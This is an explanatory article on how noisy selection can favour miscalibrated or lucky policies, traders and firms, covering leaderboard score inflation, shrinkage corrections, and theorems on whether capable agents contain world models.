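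Under common risk, selection favours a spread of actions across the lineage, whatever beliefs produce it. A lineage could match the reward frequencies, and so grow as fast as possible, if 80% of its copies were certain that the environment would reward the task and the other 20% were certain that it would reward conduct. Every copy would be badly overconfident. If every copy instead correctly put the chance that the task would be rewarded at 80% and tried to maximise its own reward, all of them would always do the task, and the lineage would die out despite being perfectly calibrated.

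Ordinary training by reward does not lead to matching either. Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks for 20,000 generations in an environment with 144 different situations. Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward. Others learned by REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method. A predicting network that kept retraining on its whole history came within 0.0011 of the best possible growth rate. The REINFORCE networks fell short of that rate by at least 1.1, and the gap was still widening, because they were moving towards always taking the action that the environment rewarded more often.

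That is what an individual copy should do to earn the most reward, so the training worked as designed. But it pushed the networks away from the behaviour that makes a lineage grow fastest. The networks were small, and Brennan and colleagues do not claim that the same mechanisms apply to deployed language models. Their mathematical results describe an idealised process of copying and elimination.

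### How the horizon changes the winner

The growth rate describes what happens over a very long time. To see how much a short horizon matters, suppose that two lineages of equal size face the 80–20 environment under common risk. In the matched lineage, 80% of copies do the task, and in the overconfident lineage, 90% do. Each task generation multiplies the overconfident lineage's size relative to the matched one by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and each conduct generation multiplies it by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. It takes almost six task generations to make up for one conduct generation, but task generations are only four times as common, so the overconfident lineage falls behind in the long run.

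| Generations | Most bad generations the overconfident lineage can have and still lead | Chance that it leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80% |
| 10 | 1 | 38% |
| 20 | 2 | 21% |
| 100 | 14 | 8% |

Someone who compared the lineages after one generation would wrongly pick the overconfident one four times out of five, and even after 100 generations they would do so one time in twelve. The chance of this error can also rise between generations, from 26% after six to 58% after seven, because the seventh gives the overconfident lineage just enough time to recover from a single setback. A developer who moved the cut-off by one generation could easily reverse the result.

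Averaging lineage sizes over many contests would make the problem worse. Across all possible histories of 100 generations, the overconfident lineage's average size is about 4,700 times the matched lineage's. It becomes enormous in the few histories with very few bad generations, and those histories account for most of the average. But it is the smaller of the two in 92% of histories, and in a history with exactly 80 good generations it is about 1% as large as the matched lineage.

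A small lineage can also die out by chance. If each copy in a matched lineage of ten chooses independently, all ten will do the task in about 11% of generations. The environment rewards conduct in a fifth of those, so while the lineage remains that small, its chance of dying out in each generation is about 2%, compared with 7% for the overconfident lineage. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (2020) replaces the long-run growth rate with measures of fitness that account for extinction and a limited horizon. It also points out that the strategy with the highest growth rate is very different from the one with the least variable growth.

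### Do markets select accurate traders?

Financial markets are a natural test of this reasoning because traders bet on their beliefs and reinvest what they win. In economics, the market selection hypothesis is the claim that markets transfer wealth to the traders with the most accurate beliefs.

Blume and Easley describe a simple market where the hypothesis holds. In each period, either A or B occurs. Traders can buy one asset that pays 1 if A occurs and another that pays 1 if B occurs. All traders save the same fraction of their wealth. They have logarithmic utility, which leads them to divide their savings between the two assets in proportion to the probabilities they assign to A and B. The price of each asset is then the average probability that traders assign to its outcome, weighted by their wealth.

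Suppose A has an 80% chance of occurring. One trader believes this, another believes the chance is 90%, and they start with equal wealth. The price of the A asset is then 0.85. If A occurs, the overconfident trader's share of wealth rises from 50% to 0.5 × 0.9/0.85, or 53%. If B occurs, it falls to 33%. The ratio of their wealth changes by the same factors as the ratio of the two lineages, so the overconfident trader has the same 38% chance of being ahead after ten periods.

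Each trader's share of the wealth in this market changes by Bayes' rule, as the probability of a hypothesis would. A trader with correct beliefs eventually owns almost everything, and prices become correct. If nobody is correct, the trader whose beliefs are closest to the truth ends up with almost everything, and prices come to reflect that trader's mistaken beliefs.

Selection can be slow when errors are small. In the example, the overconfident trader's wealth typically falls to 1% of the accurate trader's in about 104 periods. If the true chance is instead 50% and the mistaken trader believes it is 55%, the same decline takes about 900 periods. If the trader believes it is 52%, the decline takes about 5,800 periods, or around 23 years at one bet per trading day. Traders with slightly wrong beliefs could therefore hold substantial wealth for a whole career, even in a market where theory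 predicts they will eventually vanish.

Patience matters as well as accuracy. A trader's discount factor measures how much the trader values consumption in the next period compared with consumption now. Blume and Easley define a survival index:

survival index = log(discount factor) − D(truth‖beliefs)

Any trader with a lower index than another trader vanishes in the long run. An accurate trader with a discount factor of 0.94 has an index of −0.062. The overconfident trader, with a divergence of 0.044 and a discount factor of 0.99, has an index of −0.054, so the overconfident trader takes over and the price of the A asset converges to 0.9 instead of 0.8. The accurate trader wins more from the bets but consumes too much of the winnings. In competition between AI products, a low price or a popular interface might compensate for poor judgment in a similar way.

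*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves that when people can trade on every possible outcome (complete markets), survival depends only on beliefs and discount factors, not on attitudes to risk. All else being equal, the market favours traders who learn by Bayes' rule and whose initial beliefs do not rule out the truth. Among those traders, selection depends on how many parameters each has to learn in their model.

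These conclusions can fail when markets are incomplete. Suppose the only asset is a savings account, so nobody can bet on job losses. Someone who greatly overestimates their chance of losing their job saves more than better-informed neighbours and may end up wealthier.

*Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) reviews other results on the market selection hypothesis. Sandroni (2000) confirmed it for complete markets with a finite number of traders and a total supply of goods that neither grows without limit nor shrinks to nothing. Yan (2008) found that it can fail when the supply does either. De Long and colleagues (1991) studied "noise traders", who trade on mistaken beliefs as if they were information, and found that the hypothesis can also fail in a model of only part of an economy. In an earlier model by Blume and Easley, it failed because traders chose what to invest in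 but not how much to save.

Prices can also stay wrong even as the mistaken traders' share of wealth goes to zero. Massari attributes this finding to Kogan and colleagues, among others, who studied economies where nobody consumes anything until the end. The mistaken traders can keep affecting prices if they are overconfident about assets that pay only in extremely unlikely events.

Massari's own counterexample has the opposite result. Accurate traders lose everything, but prices still become accurate. An urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. In each period, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another ball of the same colour. Skilled traders can see inside the urn, so they always know the exact chance of red. Unskilled traders each have a fixed belief about that chance, and they form a continuum whose beliefs cover every value between 0 and 1.

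The proportion of red balls gradually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Whatever that value is, some unskilled traders happened to believe almost exactly that from the start. As those traders gain wealth, the group as a whole comes to act as if it had correct beliefs. If seven of the first ten draws are red, for example, the urn contains eight red balls out of twelve, which is the same proportion that Bayesian updating gives from an even spread of beliefs.

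Because the two groups' beliefs are collectively equally good, the group that saves more wins. Most unskilled traders think prices are wrong and expect to profit from them. In Massari's model, a risk-aversion parameter determines how high expected returns affect saving. If the parameter is below 1, traders who expect high returns save more, so the unskilled group slowly accumulates all the wealth. If it is above 1, they save less and the skilled group wins.

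When the parameter is 0.5, the ratio of the skilled group's consumption to the unskilled group's falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of time, so after 100 times as many periods it is about a tenth as large. The wealth goes to the few unskilled traders whose fixed guesses matched the urn's final proportion, and nobody could have identified them before the first draw.

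## How can luck put a badly informed policy on top?

In Massari's urn market, the traders who end up rich are those whose fixed guesses happened to be right. Similarly, a developer who tests many finished policies on a few runs each and keeps the one with the highest realised reward may choose a policy that got lucky.

### The winner's curse

Suppose a developer has fifty careful policies, each of which earns an average reward of 1.0 per episode (one complete attempt at the task), with a standard deviation of 1. The developer runs each policy for ten episodes and averages its rewards. Most of these averages fall within about 0.3 of 1.0, but the highest is typically about 1.7. The policy with the highest average will still earn an average of 1.0 per episode in future.

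Statisticians call this the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. If N equally good policies each run for n episodes, and their averages are roughly normally distributed, the winner's score is too high by about:

m × σ / √n

Here σ is the standard deviation per episode and m is the expected highest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of m is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.54 for ten, 2.25 for fifty and 3.24 for a thousand. The curse therefore grows slowly as candidates are added, and running four times as many episodes halves it.

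The winner's curse does not by itself favour bad policies. If the developer adds fifty worse policies, with a mean of 0.8 and the same standard deviation of 1, one of them comes first after ten episodes about 16% of the time. Selecting a worse policy is therefore a common mistake, but a policy from the better group still wins most of the time.

### Selection for variance

The result changes if the worse policies also take bigger risks. Suppose they place large bets without checking the odds, so that their scores have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 3. In the table, all average scores are assumed to be normally distributed.

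| Episodes per policy | Best careful score, on average | Best gambling score, on average | Chance that one gambler outscores one careful policy | Chance that a gambler comes first of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.71 | 2.93 | 42% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 1.22 | 1.47 | 26% | 97% |
| 500 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 8% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 2% | 11% |

After 100 episodes, a gambler loses to a careful policy in about three out of four pairings, but a gambler almost always ranks first overall. First place goes to the highest score, and the gamblers' scores are three times as spread out as the careful policies' scores. Rewards are added rather than compounded here, so this advantage doesn't come from the compounding that let overconfident lineages lead for a while.

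The best scores of the two groups become equal at about 500 episodes. With ten policies in each group, this would happen at about 240 episodes, and with a thousand in each, at about 1,050. A developer who compares more policies therefore also needs to test each one over more episodes.

*A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes the limiting case, which the organisation theorist James March worked out in 1991. Firms draw their performance from normal distributions with different means and variances. As the number of firms grows without limit, the top performer is likely to be the one with the highest variance, whatever its mean. A weak firm that can win only by finishing first therefore has a reason to take excessive risks.

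### When a higher score is a worse sign

Suppose the developer picks one of the 100 policies at random and looks at its ten-episode average. If the average is 1.0, there is a 75% chance that the policy is careful. At 1.5 the chance is 53%, at 2.0 it is 4%, and at 3.0 it is practically zero. Above about 1.0, a higher average is evidence that the policy has a lower expected reward.

*Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) studies this pattern using a model in which success makes further success more likely. Liu and Tsay explain that performance in the model depends on merit and on how strongly early luck is amplified, and that people differ more in this amplification than in merit. The very top performers are therefore mostly people whose luck was amplified most, and those just below them have the highest expected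 merit.

Liu and Tsay report that, among 8,297 acts in the US Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008, those with a Top 20 hit reached only about 40th to 45th place, on average, with their next single. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted position for their next single. Chart positions also depend on marketing and fashion, so this is stronger evidence for the predicted pattern than for the mechanism behind it.

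Forecasting contests can also reward poor judgement. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement, because people who overreact to what they see make more extreme predictions. Suppose an outcome is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and two forecasters each see the outcome plus random noise with the same variance. The best forecast is half the value they see, since half of its variance is noise. The overreacting forecaster reports the full value. An extreme outcome, say above 2, occurs about 228 times in 10,000 rounds.

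| Forecaster | Forecasts above 2 | How many were right | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 23 | 14 | 0.5 |
| Overreacting | 786 | 144 | 1.0 |

The overreacting forecaster correctly predicts ten times as many extreme events but has twice the squared error. Denrell and Fang tested this in two laboratory experiments and on the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. In the survey, the economist with the most correct extreme forecasts had the worst overall record. Denrell (2013) adds in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that people admired contrarians with one or two big successes, but the most accurate forecasters were those closest to conventional opinion. Scoring every forecast, including the failures people forget, removes the overreacting forecaster's advantage.

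### Retesting and shrinkage

The simplest correction for a lucky score is to retest the winner on fresh episodes and ignore its first score. On average, the new score equals the policy's expected reward. But in the example, about nine of the ten highest scorers after ten episodes are gamblers. Retesting those ten would show how poor the gamblers are, but it would usually leave only one careful policy to choose, and the other 49 careful policies would not be retested.

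Retesting erratic policies also takes many episodes. It takes 900 episodes for the standard error of a gambler's average to fall to 0.1, half the gap between the two groups. Running all ten finalists for that long takes 9,000 episodes, nine times as many as the original contest.

Shrinkage needs no new episodes. It pulls every score towards the overall average, and pulls hardest on the scores that contain most luck:

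adjusted score = overall average + w × (score − overall average)

The weight w is the variance in true quality among the candidates, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to luck in the score. In the example, the candidates' expected rewards average 0.9 and have a variance of 0.01. Luck in a ten-episode average has a variance of 0.1 for a careful policy and 0.9 for a gambler, so w is about 0.09 for the careful policy and 0.01 for the gambler. The best careful score shrinks from 1.71 to 0.97, and the best gambling score from 2.93 to 0.92. The careful group correctly comes out ahead after ten episodes instead of 500.

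Shrinkage corrects the ranking only because the two groups get different weights. Applying the same weight to every policy would lower the winner's score but leave the ranking unchanged. Shrinkage also underrates policies that really are exceptional. A volatile policy with a true expected reward of 2.0 would get an adjusted score of about 0.91 after ten episodes.

A more dangerous failure happens when a policy's risk doesn't show in its scores. Suppose a policy that ignores a rare hazard earns 1.2 in 99% of episodes and loses 38.8 in the other 1%, so its expected reward is 0.8. Ten episodes will contain no loss 90% of the time. All ten scores will then be 1.2, and a developer who estimates luck from their spread will conclude that the policy's expected reward is exactly 1.2.

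### Luck that lasts

In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show that how well repeated rounds of selection filter out luck depends on whether luck changes between rounds and on how common extreme luck is.

In the paper's model, half of all firms have a skill of 1 and half have a skill of 0. Performance is skill plus luck. Each period, new firms, half of them skilled on average, replace the worst-performing 10%. When every firm gets new luck each period, the share of skilled firms keeps rising. The paper proves this for any continuous distribution of luck, in a version with infinitely many firms and no replacements.

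In the other case, each firm keeps the luck it started with. If this luck is normally distributed, the skilled share still rises. But in simulations of fifty firms whose luck followed a long-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common, the skilled share rose at first and then fell back almost to half. Firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

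If a firm's luck never changes, its performance doesn't either, so its survival shows only that its performance is above the current bar. The next table shows the share of skilled firms among firms above a given bar, using the paper's two distributions.

| Bar | Normal luck | Long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 53% |

A skilled firm needs luck of 9 to pass a threshold of 10, while an unskilled firm needs luck of 10. Luck of 10 is far rarer than luck of 9 under the normal distribution, but nearly as common under the long-tailed one, where passing the threshold is therefore almost no evidence of skill.

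Raising the bar slightly above c removes unskilled firms whose luck is just above c and skilled firms whose luck is just above c − 1. Each group fails at its hazard rate, which is the density of luck at the group's cutoff divided by the probability of exceeding that cutoff. With long-tailed luck, the hazard rate eventually falls as luck increases, so the skilled firms, whose cutoff is lower, begin to fail faster than the unskilled ones. The survivors' average performance still rises throughout, so someone who watched only the scores would not notice this change.

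In machine learning, a policy tested repeatedly on the same questions has the same luck with them each time, until the questions change. The average score over many pass-or-fail questions is close to normally distributed, so the reversal is unlikely. It is more plausible when a few enormous payoffs dominate the reward, as they can in trading.

Evolutionary searches can also keep a lucky score from lasting by limiting how long a candidate stays in the population. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) searched for good neural network designs with a population of 100 trained networks. In each cycle, the algorithm drew 25 networks at random, trained a slightly altered copy of the most accurate one's design, and removed the oldest network in the population. The more common rule removes the worst network in the sample, so a network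 that scored well through a lucky training run could stay for the whole experiment. With the age limit, a design lasts only if its descendants also score well when trained from scratch.

Luck still has some influence. The best network in the population has a 22% chance of appearing in each sample, so if it stays the best for its whole life of 100 cycles, it produces about 22 offspring. Real and colleagues therefore retrained enlarged versions of the 20 best designs from each search, for 600 passes through the data instead of 25. Each search had already trained 20,000 networks over about a week on 450 graphics processors.

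### Leaderboards

Public leaderboards rank language models and the agents built from them by their average score on a set of tasks. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SOTA or Luck?* how much luck in the choice of tasks inflates the top scores. They repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then rescaled this excess because the samples were smaller than the benchmark.

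Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded one point on seven. The two largest estimates, 3.86 and 3.07, came from benchmarks with only 50 tasks each.

Xu and colleagues' main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks. In a February 2026 snapshot, it ranked 173 entries, and two tied for first place at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score was 0.9 percentage points too high. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the tasks, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-placed entry came first 26.4% of the time. The researchers could not clearly separate the top 13 entries.

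To check the correction, they ranked models on a random half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The top-ranked model's two scores differed by 2.38 points on average before the correction and 0.73 after. The method can overcorrect when the real differences between models are about as large as the noise. It also adjusts each score according to the model's rank, regardless of whether that model is unusually erratic.

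Larger benchmarks help, but halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. Liu and Tsay describe another effect. Each round of selection removes weak candidates, so the survivors become more alike in skill and luck accounts for more of their ranking. It can therefore be harder to tell which model is best on a leaderboard full of strong models than on one with a wide range of quality.

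### Random seeds and trading contests

Trading contests are noisier than coding benchmarks. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six language models as stock-trading agents in simulations of three periods in the US market. Returns from two runs of the same model in the same period, with different random seeds, differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. The seed sets a run's random choices, which here included the disguised names of the stocks. For comparison, the average returns of the best and worst models in the 2026 period differed by 8.7 points.

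If returns are roughly normal, a gap of 5.2 points implies that a single run has a standard deviation of about 4.6. With one run each, a model that is truly worse by 2 points would then finish ahead of the better one 38% of the time. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 1 point would take about 42 runs of each model.

*StockBench* (2025) ranked language-model agents over one four-month window and reported that most of them beat a buy-and-hold stock portfolio, which returned 0.4%. Several agents returned more than 2%. Wang's simulations were longer and used different agents, so the figures are not directly comparable, but differences of this size could easily be luck.

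More seeds would not remove the luck that every run shares. In Wang's simulations, agents that avoided growth stocks lost less in 2022, when those stocks fell, and agents that favoured them did best in 2020. An agent whose preference for or against growth stocks happened to suit the year would look skilled under every seed. After Wang accounted for exposure to the market and to styles such as growth, none of the 91 runs had a statistically significant remaining return. Separating skill from shared luck requires testing agents in other market periods, which isn't possible in a live contest because each trading day happens only once.

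Returns were also a poor measure of how well informed the agents were. Wang gave two of the models headlines about the wrong companies. Their returns fell by 2.2 points on average, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 5.3 points to a rise of 1.1, so the experiment could not show that the correct headlines had helped.

Some systems hold such contests internally. *ContestTrade* (2025) uses competing language-model agents to analyse data and propose trades, and relies on those with the best contest scores. In its two contests, the rank correlations between scores and later usefulness were 0.054 and 0.079. Under a normal approximation, the higher-scoring of two candidates would later be more useful about 52% and 53% of the time, respectively.

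## How much must a policy know to earn immediate reward?

With enough episodes, a developer can tell apart any two policies whose expected rewards differ. But as the umbrella example showed, a mistaken belief lowers reward only if it changes a decision. The accuracy a policy needs to earn the most reward therefore depends on the decisions it faces.

### Decision thresholds

Suppose a delivery robot can take a longer route or a shortcut through a door that is open 70% of the time. It earns a reward of 1 if it takes the shortcut and finds the door open, 0 if it finds the door closed, and 0.5 if it takes the longer route. The shortcut is better whenever the chance of an open door is above 50%, which is the decision threshold.

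A policy that acts as if the chance were 0.6 always takes the short cut, and so does one that acts as if it were 0.99. Both earn 0.7 on average, the same as a policy with the correct probability. More testing on this choice would never distinguish them.

Changing the reward for the longer route moves the threshold. The table shows what each policy earns on average.

| Reward for the longer route | Acts as if 0.6 | Acts as if 0.7 (correct) | Acts as if 0.99 |
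|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Varies evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.740 | 0.745 | 0.703 |

A mistaken policy loses reward only when the threshold lies between the probability it acts on and the true one. New tasks that depend on the same door have the same effect as new stakes. If the robot also carries ordinary post, for which the longer route is worth 0.8, the overconfident policy starts to lose reward. Neither mistaken policy would lose reward on a task for which the longer route is worth 0.2.

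When the stakes vary so that the probability threshold for acting is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a policy that acts on probability q when the truth is p loses (q − p)²/2 on average. This is because the threshold falls between q and p with probability |q − p|, and the average loss when it does is half that gap. The result is half the Brier score's penalty for the same error. A wide enough range of stakes therefore makes ordinary reward a proper scoring rule, even though the policy never states a probability.

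*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves general versions of both points. Nayebi constructs pairs of environments that have different underlying probabilities but the same best choice for every even-odds bet. But if an agent bets at K evenly spaced thresholds and falls short of the best possible success rate by an average fraction δ, an observer can estimate its probabilities with a mean squared error of at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). With ten thresholds, the typical error is at most 0.05 if the agent chooses perfectly and at most 0.15 if it falls 1% short.

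Small errors are hard to remove because they barely reduce reward. In the delivery example where the stakes vary evenly, a policy's probability estimate for the door could be off by 12 percentage points and the policy would lose only 1% of the available reward.

### Recovering a world model from choices

Researchers have long disagreed about whether capable agents need an internal model of their environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour can arise without one. An influential 1970 theorem by Conant and Ross Ashby supposedly showed that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the "model" in that theorem could be a policy that takes the same action in every state.

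Their own theorem uses a stricter definition, in which a world model is an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities (the chance of each next state after each action in each state). The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, where the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other.

The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A simple goal is to reach a particular state, either at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into a sequence, whose depth is the number of goals in it. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may be asked to either repair a machine or find an engineer. The agent's failure rate measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a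 failure rate of 10% achieves it at least 72% of the time.

An observer can measure a transition probability by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose the observer wants to know the chance that the robot gets through the door when it tries.

1. The observer offers two alternatives. The robot can take action A first and then get through at most k times in ten tries, or take action B first and then get through more than k times.
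2. The robot's first action commits it to one alternative, so it shows which one the robot treats as more likely to succeed.
3. The observer repeats this with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and notes where the robot switches from "more than k" to "at most k".

If the true chance is 70% on each try, the robot gets through at most six times with probability 35% and at most seven times with probability 62%. The best agent therefore switches at k = 7, and 7/10 is a good estimate of the true chance. A robot that acts as if the chance were 0.6 switches at 6, and one that acts as if it were 0.99 switches at 10.

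Both mistakes now reduce reward. At k = 6, the cautious robot picks an option with a 35% chance of success over one with a 65% chance, which makes its chance of success 46% lower. At k = 9, the overconfident robot picks a 3% chance over a 97% chance. Each value of k is a bet with a different threshold, so varying k serves the same purpose as varying the reward for the longer route.

Theorem 1 limits how far the observer's estimate can be from the true probability P, if the agent has a failure rate of at most δ on goals of depth up to n:

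error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with ten tries has depth 21, because each try adds two goals to the sequence and the first action adds one. The next table gives the largest possible error when P is 0.7.

| Goal depth | Failure rate 10% | Failure rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 | No useful limit |
| 21 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 0.015 | 0.05 |

Even an agent with a high failure rate must encode accurate probabilities if that rate is no higher on very deep goals. The proof requires competence only at a small set of either-or goals for each transition.

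Rare events are an exception at moderate depths. An event with a 1% chance happens at least once in only about 10% of ten-try sequences. The best agent therefore backs "at most k" for every k, just as an agent that thought the event impossible would. An agent could ignore a rare hazard and still be optimal on these goals.

The theorem concerns what an observer can recover from a policy, not what the agent uses. A huge lookup table that listed the right action for every goal and history would contain a world model in this sense, even though it makes no predictions. Richens and colleagues explain that if an agent plans well with a mistaken model, the same procedure recovers that model.

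### What a myopic agent's choices reveal

The bound in Theorem 1 gives no information at depth 1. Richens and colleagues studied optimal myopic agents to find out whether this was a weakness of their proof or a fact about the agents. These agents choose the action most likely to put them in one of the target states at the next step. Theorem 2 states that such an agent's policy gives only trivial bounds on the transition probabilities, leaving every value from 0 to 1 possible.

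The proof, in the paper's Appendix B, is short.

1. To be optimal, a myopic agent needs only a list of the best action for each current state and each set of target states.
2. Take any such list, and imagine an environment in which all actions have the same transition probabilities. Every action is then equally good, so the list is optimal there.
3. Those shared probabilities could have any values, so the list cannot rule out any value for a given transition.

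The construction depends on ties between actions. It proves that someone who sees only the agent's choices can't exclude the possibility that actions make no difference, but the choices could still be informative to someone who knew that actions did matter. If an observer knew there were no ties and saw a robot push a door instead of pulling it, they could infer that pushing was more likely to work, but not whether the chances were 51% and 49% or 99% and 1%.

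The theorem also does not show that myopic agents know little. In an environment with 20 states, there are more than a million possible sets of target states, and the theorem's agent needs a best action for each set in each state. An agent trained on one fixed immediate reward needs only 20 best actions, one per state. By comparison, if there are 5 actions, the full table of transition probabilities has 2,000 entries.

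In the delivery example, immediate choices revealed the robot's implied probability because the longer route gave a known reward, which the observer could raise or lower. Nayebi's threshold bets likewise compare an event with a lottery of known probability, and his result covers events that are only one step away. This doesn't conflict with Theorem 2, where the only alternatives are other actions whose chances are also unknown. A short horizon therefore hides a policy's errors only if the immediate choices never test them.

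### Testing the recovery procedure

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents on each amount of data, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
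|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Agents with more training data could handle deeper goals. Across these agents, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which the average failure rate was at most 4%. But for a fixed amount of data, deeper queries soon stopped reducing the error. After 10,000 steps, an agent has tried each action in each state about 100 times on average. If an event has a 20% chance, its observed frequency over 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03, so most of the remaining error probably came from the agent's limited data.

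All the agents failed completely on some goals, so Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about them. The recovery procedure still worked well on average. But the agents were model-based. They estimated transition probabilities from their data and used them to plan. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from the choices of agents that plan with one. It doesn't test whether an agent trained only on reward would develop a model.

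### How far the result extends

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that real agents don't fail at the same rate on all goals. They prove that if a policy is not optimal and uses only the current state and the goal, its failure rate gets arbitrarily close to 100% on some sufficiently deep goals. For example, if a robot performs one step 90% as reliably as an optimal robot, it achieves a goal that requires that step 50 times only 0.5% as often.

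This makes Theorem 1's assumption less realistic for deep goals, though it does not contradict the theorem, which applies at a fixed depth. Lu and colleagues argue that agents often succeed with a completely wrong model of parts of the environment that don't matter for the task. For example, a web agent's success may depend on a single step such as logging in. They propose checking each transition separately. For an agent that makes no mistakes on goals with ten tries, their bound on the error is 0.045. But their algorithm takes the true probability as an input, so it can certify an agent only in an environment the tester already understands.

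*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes the assumptions that the agent never chooses at random and can see everything. It proves that randomised policies also reveal the transition probabilities if their failure rate is below 50%. The method needs this limit because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices contain no information about the environment.

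Cifuentes's result for partly hidden environments is weaker than it may sound. It holds even for a robot with no sensors, because the goals set no time limit and the robot can wander at random until it has tried the door often enough. Its only real decision is which alternative to commit to at the start. The goals also refer to the robot's true location, so it can succeed without knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that if goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the transition probabilities.

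Nayebi's results on memory apply more directly to low-information strategies. Suppose two equally common histories end with the same observation, but an event has an 80% chance of following one and a 20% chance of following the other. A policy that remembers which history occurred can bet on the more likely outcome and win 80% of the time. A policy that has forgotten must bet the same way in both cases, so it wins only 50% of the time. Reward therefore favours remembering the difference, but only if the tasks include bets that depend on it.

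### Models that are right only where it matters

In reinforcement learning, a model is called value-equivalent to the real environment if it gives the same expected values for the policies and tasks under consideration, even if it is wrong about everything else. Suppose the short cut takes the robot to a building's east entrance 60% of the time and its west entrance 10% of the time, and otherwise the robot gets stuck. If reaching either entrance earns a reward of 1, a model that swaps the two probabilities still gives the correct expected reward of 0.7.

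A new task can expose the error. If the west entrance becomes worth only 0.2, the short cut's true expected reward is 0.62, but the model's estimate is 0.22. A robot using the model would switch to the longer route and earn 0.5.

Value equivalence is still a stricter requirement than getting a single decision right. The policy that acts as if the door were open 99% of the time has the wrong expected reward for the short cut, but it chooses correctly when the longer route gives a reward of 0.5.

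A partial model can be more useful than a complete one. Zhu observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues prove in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) that agents that can achieve a broad range of goals expressed in language must have partial world models. In their robotics tests, planning with partial models earned more reward than planning with full ones because the planner considered fewer possible actions.

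An agent needs a different kind of knowledge to adapt to changes in its environment. According to Richens and colleagues, Richens and Everitt (2024) showed that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model. Suppose a machine's state records whether it is hot and whether its warning light is on. To plan under normal conditions, an agent needs to know how likely each combination is after each action, but not whether heat turns on the light or a faulty light heats the machine. If heat turns on the light and someone removes the bulb, an agent that believes the reverse will wrongly expect the machine to cool down.

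### When selection favours ignorance

A policy may have knowledge it doesn't need. When the longer route is fixed at 0.5, the accurate policy and the two mistaken ones earn the same reward, so ignorance can persist, but selecting on reward doesn't favour it.

A penalty for computation changes this. Suppose the accurate policy loses 0.01 of reward per delivery for calculating the exact probability. It then earns 0.69, while the mistaken policies still earn 0.70. If each type is copied in proportion to its reward, the ratio of mistaken to accurate policies doubles about every 48 rounds. Some theories of evolved perception also rely on penalties of this kind.

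If the stakes vary evenly instead, the same deduction of 0.01 lowers the accurate policy's reward from 0.745 to 0.735. That is less than the 0.740 earned by the policy that acts as if the chance were 0.6, but more than the 0.703 earned by the overconfident policy. Selection would then favour a rough estimate over an exact one, but still remove the policy with the large error. Limited memory has a similar effect, because a policy that can store only a few facts earns the most reward by storing those that most improve its decisions.

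Knowing how often the door is open is also different from knowing whether it is open now. A robot with a camera on the door could take the short cut when the door was open and the longer route when it was closed. If the longer route earns 0.5, the robot would earn 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 instead of 0.70. Selecting on reward therefore favours using the camera, even when the stakes never change, as long as doing so subtracts less than 0.15 from the reward for each delivery.

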